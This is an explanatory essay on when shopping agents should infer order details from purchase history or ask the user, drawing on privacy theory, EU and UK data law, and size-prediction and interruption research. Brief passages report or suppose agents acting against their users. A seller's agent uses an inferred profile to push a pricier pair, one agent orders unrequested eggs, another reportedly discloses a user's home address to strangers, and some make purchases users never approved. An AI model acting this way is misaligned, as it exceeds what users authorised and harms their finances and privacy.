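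Sunstein's three explanations for default effects have different implications for the four designs. If people keep a default because they put off changing it, a draft cart is fairly safe because nothing is bought until they act, but a cancellation period is much riskier because the purchase goes through if they do nothing. If people take a default as a recommendation, the agent should make clear that "size 42" comes from old orders and isn't advice about fit. If changing a default feels like a loss, a runner who sees a $160 pair in the cart may be reluctant to swap it for a $120 pair they would happily have chosen themselves.

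Users may check an agent's guesses less carefully as the guesses become more accurate. If an agent gets the size right 95% of the time, a runner will see one mistake in every twenty orders on average, and may stop reading the confirmations. A confirmation they don't read protects them no better than a hidden guess, and may leave them worse off because the shop can point out that they approved the order.

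Designers can ask users to check less. An agent that requests approval for every pair of socks trains people to tap "yes" without checking, so it could save confirmations for expensive or unusual orders. Within an order, it could first show the details that are uncertain or expensive to get wrong. Someone buying running shoes should see "size 42, though your last two pairs were 43" before the colour of the laces.

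The agent can also leave some details blank. It has no evidence about who will wear the shoes or when the runner needs them, so filling in "you" and "standard delivery" would present guesses as facts. If the order can't go ahead until the runner fills in both fields, the agent can't mistake silence for agreement. The agent can handle a doubtful size the same way, by offering 42 and 43 with neither selected. The runner then answers a short question in an otherwise complete order.

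Finally, the agent should record whether the user supplied each detail or only left the agent's guess unchanged. If the runner leaves a suggested 42 in place, the agent shouldn't treat it as if the runner had typed it. Otherwise, each guess the user doesn't correct will give the agent less reason to show the next one.

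## The case for limiting what an agent may infer from a person's history

A correct guess can still harm the person it is about. Suppose a runner's last two pairs of shoes were size 43, after eight pairs in 42. Feet can grow during pregnancy, and some illnesses make them swell. An agent that also sees orders for folic acid and nausea tablets might correctly conclude that the runner is pregnant and fill in 43. The shoes would fit, so the runner would have nothing to correct. But the runner bought the tablets to take them, not to reveal a pregnancy they may not have told anyone about yet.

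Better calibration doesn't resolve this objection, because a more accurate inference reveals more about the person. Showing the guess may make the exposure worse. If the agent explains that it chose size 43 because of a likely pregnancy, anyone who shares the runner's screen can read the explanation.

### Contextual integrity and a change of shoe size

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the best-known theory of why such an inference is wrong. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that each social setting has its own norms about what information people may gather there and where it may go next. A practice respects *contextual integrity* if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or personal control. A patient loses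 no privacy by telling a doctor about a pregnancy, but would lose some if the doctor told the patient's employer.

The lecture slides *Contextual integrity* describe a flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the *transmission principle*, which is the terms on which it passes from one to the other. The flow respects privacy if all five fit established norms. For the runner's folic acid, they might be:

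| Feature | When the runner buys the tablets | When the agent orders shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The runner | The runner |
| Sender | The runner | An agent that reads the pharmacy orders |
| Recipient | The pharmacy | The company that runs the agent |
| Information | An order for folic acid | A probable pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | Use it to supply the tablets | Use it to predict other purchases |

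Everything except the subject has changed. If a shoe shop uses the runner's last two orders to suggest another 43, hardly anything changes, because the same shop is using the same kind of information for a purpose the runner would expect. Under the theory, the shop's inference is acceptable and the other is not, although both give the right size.

The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled, and shopping agents are too new to have many settled norms. Online shops have recommended products based on people's purchases for years, so judging agents by established practice might permit a lot of profiling just because it is common. One alternative is to ask whether a flow of information serves the purposes people have in that setting, but shops and customers may disagree about what those purposes are.

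Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, thinks consent to a privacy policy has a basic flaw, because people can't understand all the relevant facts when they agree. A company could point out that the runner accepted its policy, but the runner could hardly have foreseen that an agent would one day combine information about folic acid and shoe size. Nissenbaum would instead use the social context to limit what a website may collect and share, regardless of what its users have agreed to.

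### What purchase records reveal

The pregnancy example is invented, but Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, tested how much real orders reveal. They had the purchase histories of 4,248 US Amazon customers, about 1.8 million purchases, and the customers' answers to a survey about themselves. For each trait, they trained a model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest. The models used only which of 1,619 product categories a person had ever bought from, without dates, quantities or most of the detail in product titles.

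The researchers measured success with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The health and lifestyle questions covered everyone in the customer's household or on the same account, which made the results less clear, so they also reported AUCs for people who lived alone and did not share their account.

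| Trait | All customers | People who lived alone and shared no account |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Regular cigarette use | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Regular marijuana use | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The diabetes result needs caution because only 61 people who lived alone and shared no account reported the condition, so the test set would have contained about a dozen of them. An AUC of 0.82 is roughly what a model would score if it could flag three quarters of people with diabetes while also flagging a quarter of everyone else. It does not mean that the model is right about 82% of people. Among 1,000 people like these, about 68 would have diabetes. The model would flag 51 of them and 233 people without the condition. That might be accurate enough for an advertiser, but an agent that stored "has diabetes" as a fact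 about each person flagged would be wrong more than four times in five.

Some single purchases revealed far more than others. People who had bought a container for used needles had more than seven times the odds of reporting diabetes in their household, and people who had bought rolling paper had more than thirty times the odds of marijuana use. When Berke and colleagues added footwear to a model based only on book purchases, it became better at predicting gender but not necessarily anything else. Adding more categories improved predictions for most traits, and the scores for diabetes, race and older age were still rising when the last category was added. An agent that can read every account a person has would have much more data than these models did.

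A language model can also read product titles, dates and e-mails, and put its conclusions in words. BehaviorMem and the software from Shaikh and colleagues already turn ordinary records into written descriptions of people, although the tests of these systems didn't measure how well a model detects illness.

### What European law requires of a shoe order

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers profiling by companies, even when it goes no further than a shoe size, and names economic situation, health, personal preferences and behaviour among the things that profiling can evaluate. The GDPR permits profiling, subject to conditions:

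| Rule | What the company must do | What it means for the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways | Suggesting a size from old shoe orders is probably compatible, but estimating the runner's health is much harder to defend |
| Data minimization | Use only the data it needs for the purpose | A size needs shoe orders and returns, not groceries |
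| Right to object | Stop profiling for direct marketing on request, and justify some other profiling if the person objects | The runner can end marketing based on past orders |
| Automated decisions | Meet extra conditions when a decision without human involvement has legal or similarly significant effects | Choosing size 42 will rarely qualify, but refusing to let the runner pay in instalments might |

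The GDPR protects some kinds of data more strictly, including data about health, sexual orientation and religion. A company may not process these *special categories* unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that the stricter protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation. The court added that combining such data can produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

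In case C-21/23, the court applied this reasoning to shopping. A pharmacy had sold medicines through an online platform, and the court considered it enough that someone could deduce a customer's health from the order, as Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* explains. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, this holds even if the deduction is wrong or the seller never meant to make it, and in some cases even if the customer was buying for a relative.

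Few people could deduce anything about a user's health from one order of running shoes, but the same order alongside folic acid and compression socks could suggest pregnancy. If the agent writes "probably pregnant" in its memory, the company holds health data about the user whether or not the user is pregnant.

A company needs a legal ground to process even ordinary data. It might argue that it must profile customers to deliver the service they signed up for. Meta made a similar argument for combining Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites. In case C-252/21, the CJEU (2023) accepted this ground only where the processing is "objectively indispensable", meaning that the contract's main purpose can't be achieved without it. Matheson's *CJEU ruling on the intersection of data protection and competition law* reports that the court found personalized content useful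 to Facebook's users but doubted that it was necessary, since Meta could offer the network without it.

By analogy, a shop can sell shoes without inferring anyone's size, because it can ask. A service whose main purpose is to remember what people like and shop for them has a better argument, at least for the preferences it needs. Otherwise, the company could ask for consent or rely on its legitimate interests. For legitimate interests, the CJEU required Meta to tell users what the interest was, to process only what that interest strictly required, and to show that users' own interests did not outweigh it. The court also asks whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. Asking a clarifying question is often less intrusive than searching someone's pharmacy orders, so being able to ask weakens the company's case for searching. The company could reply that asking doesn't work as well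 if customers hate it.

The age of the data also matters. According to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*, the court later ruled that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without limits on time or type. That judgment concerned advertising, but a shop that keeps ten years of orders to predict which shoes a customer will buy next week would have trouble explaining why it needs them all.

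### What regulators have told the builders of agents

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidelines for organizations that use agents. The guidelines don't cover private use at home. They illustrate data minimization with an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, which would expose everyone on it, or ask the organizer about that one employee. A shopping agent could apply the same principle by calling a small program that reads the shoe orders and returns only "43, fairly likely". The orders would never reach the language model. The weighted count of past sizes is simple enough for such a program to compute.

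The AEPD also recommends deciding what data each step of a task needs. Searching the catalogue requires a shoe size but no name or address, while arranging delivery requires an address but no purchase history. For automated decisions, the AEPD repeats the European test that a decision has a significant effect if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a long-lasting effect, or exclude or discriminate against them. Choosing a shoe that doesn't fit wouldn't meet that test.

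The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its early views in January 2026. *Data protection and privacy risks* warns companies against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day, and warns that an agent may infer and use special category data in a task that seems unrelated to it. A company should check for this in advance, then either find a legal basis and tell people, or restrict the agent technically. Explicit consent is a weak basis unless people have a real choice, for example because the agent also works acceptably without the sensitive data. An agent that shops for shoes could easily meet that condition by asking anyone who declines for their shoe size.

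Accuracy is a data protection matter too. The ICO notes that one false item in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, and that an agent may pass information it has made up to other tools and agents. If an agent helping a runner buy shoes wrongly records that she is pregnant, she may start to see adverts for prams on other sites, with no way to tell where the mistake began.

Since February 5, 2026, UK law has generally allowed wholly automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards. It had generally banned them before (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The rules remain stricter where a decision uses special category data (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance on ADM*), so an inferred pregnancy could change which rules apply to a credit decision. The regulator's draft guidance on the new rules was open for comment until May 29, 2026.

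California's regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. People get notice of its use, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. The regulations don't cover an agent's choice of running shoes, though they could cover a decision about a loan to pay for them. The state's general privacy law treats inferences that a business draws to build a consumer's profile as personal information, including inferences about shoe preferences.

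These rules all allow an agent to suggest a shoe size based on earlier orders. They place much tighter limits on the wider profile and on what a company does with it after the shoes arrive.

### When the seller's agent holds the profile

A record that helps an agent find the right shoes for a runner also helps a shop work out how poor a deal the runner would accept. Suppose two pairs would suit the runner. One is worth $150 to them and sells for $120, so they gain $30 and the shop earns $20. The other is worth $155 to them and sells for $150, so they gain only $5 and the shop earns $50.

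If the shop knows nothing about the runner, it might expect a 30% chance that they would accept the more expensive pair. Recommending that pair would earn $15 on average, so the shop does better to recommend the cheaper one, which we can assume the runner would accept. But the agent could learn from the runner's calendar and past orders that they have a race on Sunday and have paid $150 before. If this raises the chance to 80%, the more expensive pair earns $40 on average, and a profit-seeking agent would switch its recommendation. The agent would then be using accurate information about the runner against them, while the runner would see only a sensible pair of shoes in the right size.

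A profile can also change the price a customer pays. Say a pair of running shoes costs the shop $100 to supply, and two runners would pay at most $140 and $160. If the shop must charge both the same price, its best choice is $140, for a profit of $80. If it can tell the runners apart, it can charge each their maximum and make $100, and the second runner pays $20 more for the same shoes. But personalized prices can also help poorer customers. If the first runner could pay only $110, a shop with one price would charge $160 and leave that runner without shoes, while a shop with two prices would sell to both. EU consumer law doesn't forbid personalized prices, but a trader must tell online customers when an automated decision has personalized a price.

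The conflict can extend to medical services. Berke and colleagues point out that Amazon owns an online pharmacy and a chain of clinics. US health privacy rules protect the clinics' records from the rest of the company, but no similar barrier stops Amazon from using shopping data to market medical services. The researchers have no evidence that Amazon does this. They also warn that models trained to place advertisements may infer race or health from purchases without anyone intending it. A model trained to recommend shoes for profit could do the same.

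A user's own agent has less reason to favour one shop, unless shops pay it commission, but it may know much more about the user. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ICO report highlights how rise of agentic AI could transform the way consumers shop* describes a future in which a personal agent checks the user's bank account to see whether a purchase fits the month's budget. The agent could then infer a price limit instead of asking for it. But this would also let the agent's maker see the user's finances, which is the information a seller would need to set a personalized price. The ICO lists this concentration of personal information among the new risks of agents.

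### Designs that give less away

People who favour inference can accept much of this and still propose keeping the history, with protections. Four designs are common, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

*Storage on the device* keeps the history on the user's phone or computer, where no company can read it, sell it or lose it in a breach. The agent needs a model small enough to run there, and Yu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter shopping model suggests that this is feasible for simple purchases. But if the agent sends hard tasks to a larger model on a company's servers, the prompt includes the relevant history. The shop also still receives the user's searches and order. Even an agent that runs entirely on a phone can still infer that the user is pregnant and reveal it to someone else who uses the phone.

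*Memory that the user can inspect and delete* lets the runner find "probably pregnant" and remove it. Deletion has to remove conclusions as well as the evidence for them. BehaviorMem links each claim to the visits that support it, so deleting the folic acid record could trigger a review of the claims that depend on it. The AEPD recommends letting users switch off lasting memory in some cases, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. Such an instruction may not be enough, since agents using HabitusMem usually kept applying preferences that the user had withdrawn. The AEPD also warns about activity logs, which may keep a copy of what the user deleted from memory.

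Letting users review what an agent has stored about them has the same weakness that Nissenbaum sees in privacy policies. A runner who reads "bought compression socks" may see no reason to delete the entry, because it looks harmless until an agent combines it with other information.

*Separate profiles* keep one person's purchases apart from another's, or work history apart from home history. The AEPD recommends dividing an agent's memory by task, case or user. This would improve the agent's guess about the runner's shoe size, because the brother's shoes would no longer count as the runner's. It could also make sensitive inferences easier. In Berke and colleagues' data, diabetes was much easier to predict for people who shared neither a home nor an account, perhaps because nobody else's purchases obscured their own. A household that wants better guesses and more privacy would also need to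 limit what the agent reads within each profile.

*Limiting use to the category of purchase* would mean that an agent buying shoes reads only shoe orders. This rules out the combination with folic acid, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly for the things people buy often. In the Taobao test, BehaviorMem did almost as well in familiar areas without its written claims about shoppers. The limit reduces accuracy more when someone buys a kind of product for the first time, because the only evidence then comes from other categories.

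Sometimes the wider history is worth nothing even if privacy doesn't matter. Take the earlier costs of $15 for a wrong size and $1 for a question. Suppose the shoe orders alone make the agent 75% sure of the size, and the runner's entire shopping record would make it 80% sure:

| What the agent does | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guesses from the shoe orders | $3.75 |
| Guesses from the entire record | $3.00 |
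| Asks for the size | $1.00 |

The agent should ask in either case, so it gains nothing by reading the wider record. Reading it would be worthwhile only if it made the agent more than 93% sure. A designer can therefore have the agent start with the narrowest relevant history, ask the user when that leaves too much doubt, and search further only with the user's permission.

Even with category limits, the agent can see the change of size in the shoe orders. It needs to know only that the runner now takes a 43, and can be built so that it never records a reason. A rule against explaining size changes would be easier to enforce if a small program did the counting than if a language model read the log, because a model may connect the change to a reason without writing it down. Telling the model to keep a preference out of the wrong setting is less certain to work, and researchers have begun to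 test how often models succeed.

### Questions collect data too

A question can draw out private information that the history never held, even though the user decides what to disclose. If the agent notices the change to 43 and asks "Has anything changed with your feet?", the runner may mention the pregnancy out of politeness. The agent could instead ask "Would you like 42 or 43?", since the answer settles the order and reveals only a size. An agent that needs to know whether the shoes are for the runner can ask "Are these for you?" without asking for the other person's name.

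An answer the agent stores becomes part of the user's history, so the same limits should apply to it. The ICO expects companies to define a clear purpose for information they collect while an agent is running, as well as for the data they used to build it. A runner who says "I can't spend more than $90 this month" has given the figure for one order. If the agent keeps it, a later agent could treat it as evidence that the runner is short of money, and a lender's agent could use it too. A stated fact can also do more harm than a guess if it is shared, because the recipient has less reason to doubt it.

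The agent could attach a purpose and an expiry date to each answer. It would delete the $90 limit after the purchase or the return period, and ask before saving anything about health. Answers about other people need particular care, because if the runner types in their brother's shoe size, the brother hasn't agreed to share it and may never learn that an agent has it.

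## How often past purchases give the right answer, and what a wrong one costs

The earlier calculations assumed that ten shoe orders make an agent about 75% sure of a runner's size. Online clothes shops have tested such predictions on millions of real orders, because wrong sizes lead to returns. Their results suggest that 75% is realistic for customers with a long order history but too high for most other customers.

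### Predicting a size from orders and returns

The size on a shoe's label is only a rough guide to its actual size. *Learning Embeddings for Product Size Recommendations* (Dogani, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2019) reports that a men's US size 8 measures 10 inches at Nike and 10.2 at Adidas, a difference of more than half a US size. *SizeFlags* (Nestler, Karessli and colleagues, 2021) adds that brands convert between national sizing systems differently, and that some adapt their labels to the customers they want to attract.

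At Amazon, Sembium, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Recommending Product Sizes to Customers*, handled this by estimating a "true size" for every customer and every shoe. Their model compares the two:

score = w × (customer's true size − shoe's true size)

Here w is a scaling factor. A high score predicts that the customer will return the shoe as too small, a low score that they will return it as too large, and a score between two thresholds that it will fit. The program starts from the catalogue sizes and finds the customer sizes that best explain which shoes people kept. It then uses those customer sizes to re-estimate the shoe sizes, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. If many people who normally keep a 42 return one model in 42 as too small, the program lowers its estimate of that model's true size and may recommend a 43 to the runner. In a live test, this raised the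 share of orders that fitted by 0.49% compared with Amazon's existing recommendations.

Dogani and colleagues, who worked at the clothing retailer ASOS, used only the items that customers had kept. Their program describes each product in each size with a list of ten numbers, and each customer with the average of the lists for their past purchases. The better a size's list matches the customer's, the higher the probability the program gives that size. It correctly predicted a UK 7 for someone whose earlier shoes were a 6 and two 6.5s, which a count of past sizes could not do. *Tailor* (Candeias, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used data from the luxury marketplace Farfetch on orders, reasons for returns and items that customers had put in their shopping bags.

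| Products | Most common past size is right | Best model is right | Right size is in the model's top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shoes | 63% | 70% | 88% |
| Men's shoes | 64% | 69% | 86% |
| Women's tops | 39% | 62% | 89% |
| Men's tops | 64% | 71% | 92% |
| Women's trousers and other bottoms | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Men's trousers and other bottoms | 32% | 62% | 82% |
| Clothes at Farfetch | 33% | 56% | 82% |

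Both teams counted a prediction as right if it matched the size the customer had ordered and kept. That is too strict for people who can wear either of two neighbouring sizes, and too lenient for people who keep shoes that pinch.

If a wrong size costs $15 and a question costs $1, as above, an agent that is right 70% of the time loses $4.50 on average by guessing, so it should ask. It can still use the history to narrow the question, since "42 or 43?" would include the right answer almost nine times in ten.

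Accuracy improves with longer purchase records. For men's shoes, it rose above 75% when a customer had bought six or more pairs, but these cases made up less than a tenth of the data. More than half the customers had only one earlier purchase, so a runner with ten orders at one shop is unusual. An agent that can combine records from several shops would have more purchases to infer from.

### When the shoe is the problem

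A good prediction of a customer's size does not necessarily reduce returns. Nestler and colleagues tested personal size recommendations at Zalando, a European online fashion shop, with over 300,000 customers in each of two groups. One group received recommendations based on their own orders and returns, and the other received no advice. The recommendations raised the share of visits that ended in a purchase by 2.1% but had no significant effect on size-related returns.

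The researchers had more success with *size flags*, which tell every customer that an item runs small or large. Zalando flags an item if customers return it for its size much more often than similar items, and if it has sold enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a trial with 720,000 customers per group, flags reduced size-related shoe returns by 3.8%. For clothes, they reduced size-related returns by 4.3% for items that ran small and 6.6% for items that ran large. Zalando also reports 10% fewer size-related returns on items with size advice than on items without it, but those are different items, so the trials are better evidence.

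These effects are small, but they complicate the choice between inferring and asking. A runner who truthfully answers "42" will still get a tight pair if the shoe runs small. The agent can learn this only from other customers' returns or from the shop, not from the runner or their purchase history, so it should check how a shoe fits before it guesses or asks.

The trials tested advice that people were free to ignore. Nestler and colleagues cite research in which most customers who received a correct recommendation would not have bought that size. An agent that always ordered the recommended size might get different results.

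### How often people buy the same thing again

Groceries give a clearer picture of repetition than shoes because people buy them so often. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, looked at the last basket each customer bought in three sets of shopping records:

| Records | Average baskets per customer | Share of items the customer had bought before |
|---|---|---|
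| TaFeng, a grocery store | 6.6 | 19% |
| Dunnhumby, households at one retailer | 9.5 | 41% |
| Instacart, grocery orders | 13.2 | 60% |

The share rises with the number of baskets, so the length of the record probably explains part of the difference. Even in the Instacart data, an agent that could only reorder earlier items would have missed 40% of what people bought. Li and colleagues found repeat purchases much easier to predict than new ones. In many settings, filling the basket with the customer's most frequent items beat neural networks. A simple ranking was also competitive on Taobao.

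A request such as "get me some yogurt" makes the task easier because the agent has to choose only among yogurts. But regular yogurt buyers don't want every yogurt they have tried. *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (2023) describes a shop that sometimes recommended a new flavour that a customer had bought recently but didn't want again. The shop then tried to limit these recommendations to items the customer had bought at least twice in six months. By that standard, one past purchase of trail shoes would not be enough for an agent to order the same pair again.

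Brand loyalty also varies by product. According to the market research firm Worldpanel by Numerator, people who buy only Persil account for 21% of the detergent brand's sales by value. Only 2.6% of chocolate shoppers buy a single brand, and they spend about £16 a year on chocolate, compared with an average of £177. Many of them may look loyal only because they buy so little. For the same reason, two pairs of running shoes from one maker are weak evidence of loyalty.

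A long run of identical purchases is stronger evidence. *The statistical relationship between product life cycle and repeat purchase behavior* (2009) found that the more times in a row a convenience store customer had bought a product, the more likely they were to choose it again. The paper concludes that repetition gradually creates a preference. The longest runs may also come from people who liked the product from the start. Either way, the pattern helps an agent predict the next purchase.

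### AgenticShop's six-part checklist

Shoppers care about much more than size and brand. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticShop*, tried to work out these wider preferences from real Amazon purchases and reviews. They chose users with at least 100 reviews and kept only the type of product each user bought most, such as headphones. GPT-5-mini then described how each person shopped and wrote a checklist covering:

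- brands the person likes or avoids
- sensitivity to price
- reliance on ratings and reviews
- functions the product must have
- appearance
- sellers, shipping and service

In a test of the checklists, GPT-5-mini had to choose which of two products suited a user better, one the user had rated highly or one the user had rated poorly. It was right 81% of the time with the checklist, 70% with the purchase history, and 54% with only a shopping request. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Past purchases therefore contain information about wider preferences, and interpreting them helps. These figures may be too high, because both products came from the user's own history, which may also have shaped the checklist. Most people also leave far less evidence than someone who has written 100 reviews.

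Kim and colleagues then gave eight agents the descriptions and had them find products on the open web. They scored the agents by the share of checklist items the products satisfied. The best score was 38% when the request named an exact product, 28% when it asked generally for clothes, shoes or jewellery, and 21% when there was no request.

The agents had received a description of each user's preferences, so poor inference was not the main cause. Between 25% and 59% of their recommendations failed because the links were broken or led to the wrong kind of page. About 70% of the price failures were products over the user's budget, partly because the agents struggled to add up shipping, taxes and discounts. The agents ran on models from 2025, so today's agents would probably score higher.

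### Four ways a record can mislead

Several people may use one account. Dogani and colleagues looked for accounts whose purchases fell into separate groups of sizes, and found signs of more than one person in 2.3% of accounts that bought men's shoes and 9.5% of those that bought women's tops. The true rates are probably higher, because this method needs at least two purchases and cannot separate two people who wear the same size. The researchers removed these accounts before testing, so their accuracy figures cover only customers whose sizes are easier to predict. Candeias and colleagues kept shared accounts in their test, and their best model's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% for accounts that had bought clothes for more than one gender.

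Gifts have a similar effect. Sembium and colleagues sorted each account's shoes into groups by size and treated each group as a separate customer, so that one pair for a child would not distort the estimate of a parent's size. This improved the model's predictions of fit by up to 2.3%. The method misses gifts in the buyer's own size, which don't distort the agent's guess about size but could suggest a brand or colour the runner would never choose for themselves. Zalando leaves it to customers to switch off their personal size filter when they shop for friends and family.

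Nestler and colleagues note that the right size can also depend on the occasion and on events that alter a person's body. At Farfetch, the best model was right for only 51% of purchases by customers who had bought more than average. Candeias and colleagues suggest that these customers needed a longer history than the 20 events the model could read. But a longer history can also include more outdated purchases and purchases for other people. Long histories helped Dogani and colleagues, perhaps because they had already removed the shared accounts.

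People sometimes buy what is available or cheap instead of what they want. Amazon's customers bought whole shoe sizes more often than half sizes, but Sembium and colleagues couldn't tell whether people preferred whole sizes or the half sizes had sold out, because their data did not record which sizes were in stock. If a runner needs a 42.5 and has settled for a 42 eight times, an agent that reads only the orders will become confident in the wrong size.

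A shop could reduce this last problem by saving the available sizes and the prices of alternatives with each order. It could also ask a sample of customers who each item was for and whether it was their first choice. Their answers would show how often each of the four problems occurs and how much an agent should lower its confidence to account for it.

### What a wrong purchase costs

People make many mistaken purchases without an agent's help. Nestler and colleagues cite overall return rates of 25% to 40% for clothes bought online, and up to 75% for some categories and brands, with poor size and fit as the leading cause. The figures are at least five years old and include people who order two sizes and plan to send one back. Even so, they show that a user's own answer to "Which size?" is often wrong for the item, so an agent's guess should be judged against the accuracy of that answer.

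EU law lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but they may have to pay the return postage. The seller has to process the return, and either loses the sale or sends a second parcel. Candeias and colleagues point out that luxury shops hold few items in each size, so one wrong order can use up the stock. If the runner's agent orders a 42 and someone else then buys the last 43, a refund won't get the runner the right shoes.

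An agent could order both sizes, which would avoid the wait for a replacement but guarantee a return. Many people already do this when they are unsure. In Zalando's shoe trial, orders for several sizes of the same item rose by 11% for shoes flagged as too small and by 19% for shoes flagged as too large.

Some purchases can't be undone. The EU's right of withdrawal does not cover personalized goods or food that spoils quickly, so a runner who has a name printed on the wrong shoes may have to keep them.

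### Purchases and disclosures nobody asked for

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't requested, according to *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026). Smith had given an AI agent a photograph of a shopping list. The agent added four cartons of 18 eggs, although eggs weren't on the list, and later could find no note explaining why. The agent said it had put the eggs in a cart that Smith then checked out. If so, Smith had a chance to catch the mistake before checking out but missed it. A rule about when to ask would not have helped either, because Smith hadn't requested eggs and so the agent had no detail about them to clarify.

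Landymore also mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them there. The agent apparently had the right address but shared it when it shouldn't have, and a refund can't undo that disclosure.

A test by the payments company Visa gives a better idea of how often agents fail than such incidents do, although its shoppers were simulated. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two 82%. The shoppers mentioned only some of their needs at first, so the agents had to draw out the rest. In some failures the agent made a wrong purchase, and in others it found nothing suitable, which usually costs the user much less.

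Roberts notes that it is still unclear who must pay when an agent buys something against the user's wishes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps records of the information each party received, which can help settle disputes. But as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out, these records don't help a user whose agent bought something they never approved.

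### Which details are safest to infer

An agent can easily predict some details, such as the address for a runner's own orders, but getting them wrong can still be serious. In the table below, the entries for size and brand draw on the measurements above, and the others are judgements about ordinary purchases.

| Detail | How well history predicts it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 70% for shoes, and over 75% for men with six or more past pairs | High: a return and a delay |
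| Brand | Well for products people always rebuy, poorly where they like variety | Usually low, but higher if the new brand fits differently |
| Colour | Poorly, unless the person keeps to one | Usually low, but higher for clothes that must match |
| Quantity | Well for one pair of shoes or a regular grocery order | Low for one extra carton, high for a large order of food that spoils |
| Address | Well for the person's own orders, poorly for gifts | High: a lost parcel, or a stranger who knows where the person lives |
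| Date | Poorly, because past orders seldom reveal a new deadline | Low on most days, but the whole value of the purchase if it arrives too late |

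## What a question costs the user

In the earlier examples, a question about shoe size costs the user $1. That is three minutes for someone who values their time at $20 an hour, but typing "42" takes a few seconds. If $1 is about right, most of the cost must come from something else. The question may interrupt other work, hold up the order while the user is away, or annoy someone who has answered it before. The total greatly affects how often an agent should ask. If a question costs 10 cents instead of $1, the agent should ask about size unless it is more than 99% sure, and about colour unless it is more than 95% sure.

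How much a question burdens the user depends largely on when the agent asks it. A user who has just typed a request is still looking at the screen, so a question takes little more than the time to answer it. Ten minutes later, the user may be in the middle of writing a report, and the question would interrupt that work.

### What interruptions do to other work

Even a five-second interruption can slow people down. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University studied people doing a seven-step computer task. After an interruption of that length, people took longer than usual over the next step because they had to work out where they had left off, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009).

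In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people tasks that took about half a minute each, such as adding numbers, reading a passage or filling in a form. One group sometimes had to stop halfway through a task to choose a headline for a news story or decide whether to sell shares. The other group did the same extra tasks between the main ones.

People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% longer to fill in a form (about one second) and 27% longer to count words (about four seconds), not including the time spent on the interruption itself. Extra tasks given between the main tasks caused no measurable slowing. The group interrupted mid-task also made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in the group given the extra tasks between main tasks. Their annoyance ratings were 31% to 106% higher, depending on the main task, and their anxiety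 rose about twice as much.

The interrupted group made just as many errors on uninterrupted tasks. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, an agent that asks often may distract its user even when it is silent.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people worked faster when interrupted but felt more stress and frustration. The 48 participants played a human resources manager and answered e-mails in batches of 12. In some batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. Excluding the time spent on these questions, a batch took about 20.5 minutes with interruptions and 22.8 minutes without. The e-mails written with interruptions were slightly shorter but just as polite and accurate. Average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration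 from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about the office party.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reports that interruptions slowed people down but didn't affect their stress.

These experiments produced conflicting results on time and stress, but the time involved is small. Four seconds are worth about two cents at $20 an hour, so if a question costs the user $1, most of that must come from annoyance, stress or delay. One shopping question may also be less of a burden than the experiments suggest, because participants had to respond at once and were interrupted every few minutes. A shopping agent can send a message that the runner reads at the next break.

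### When a late answer still helps

But waiting for a break can delay the order. Suppose a shop needs the order by noon to deliver before Sunday's race. If the agent asks for a size at eleven and the runner doesn't see the message until three, the order won't arrive in time, which is far worse for the runner than an interruption would have been.

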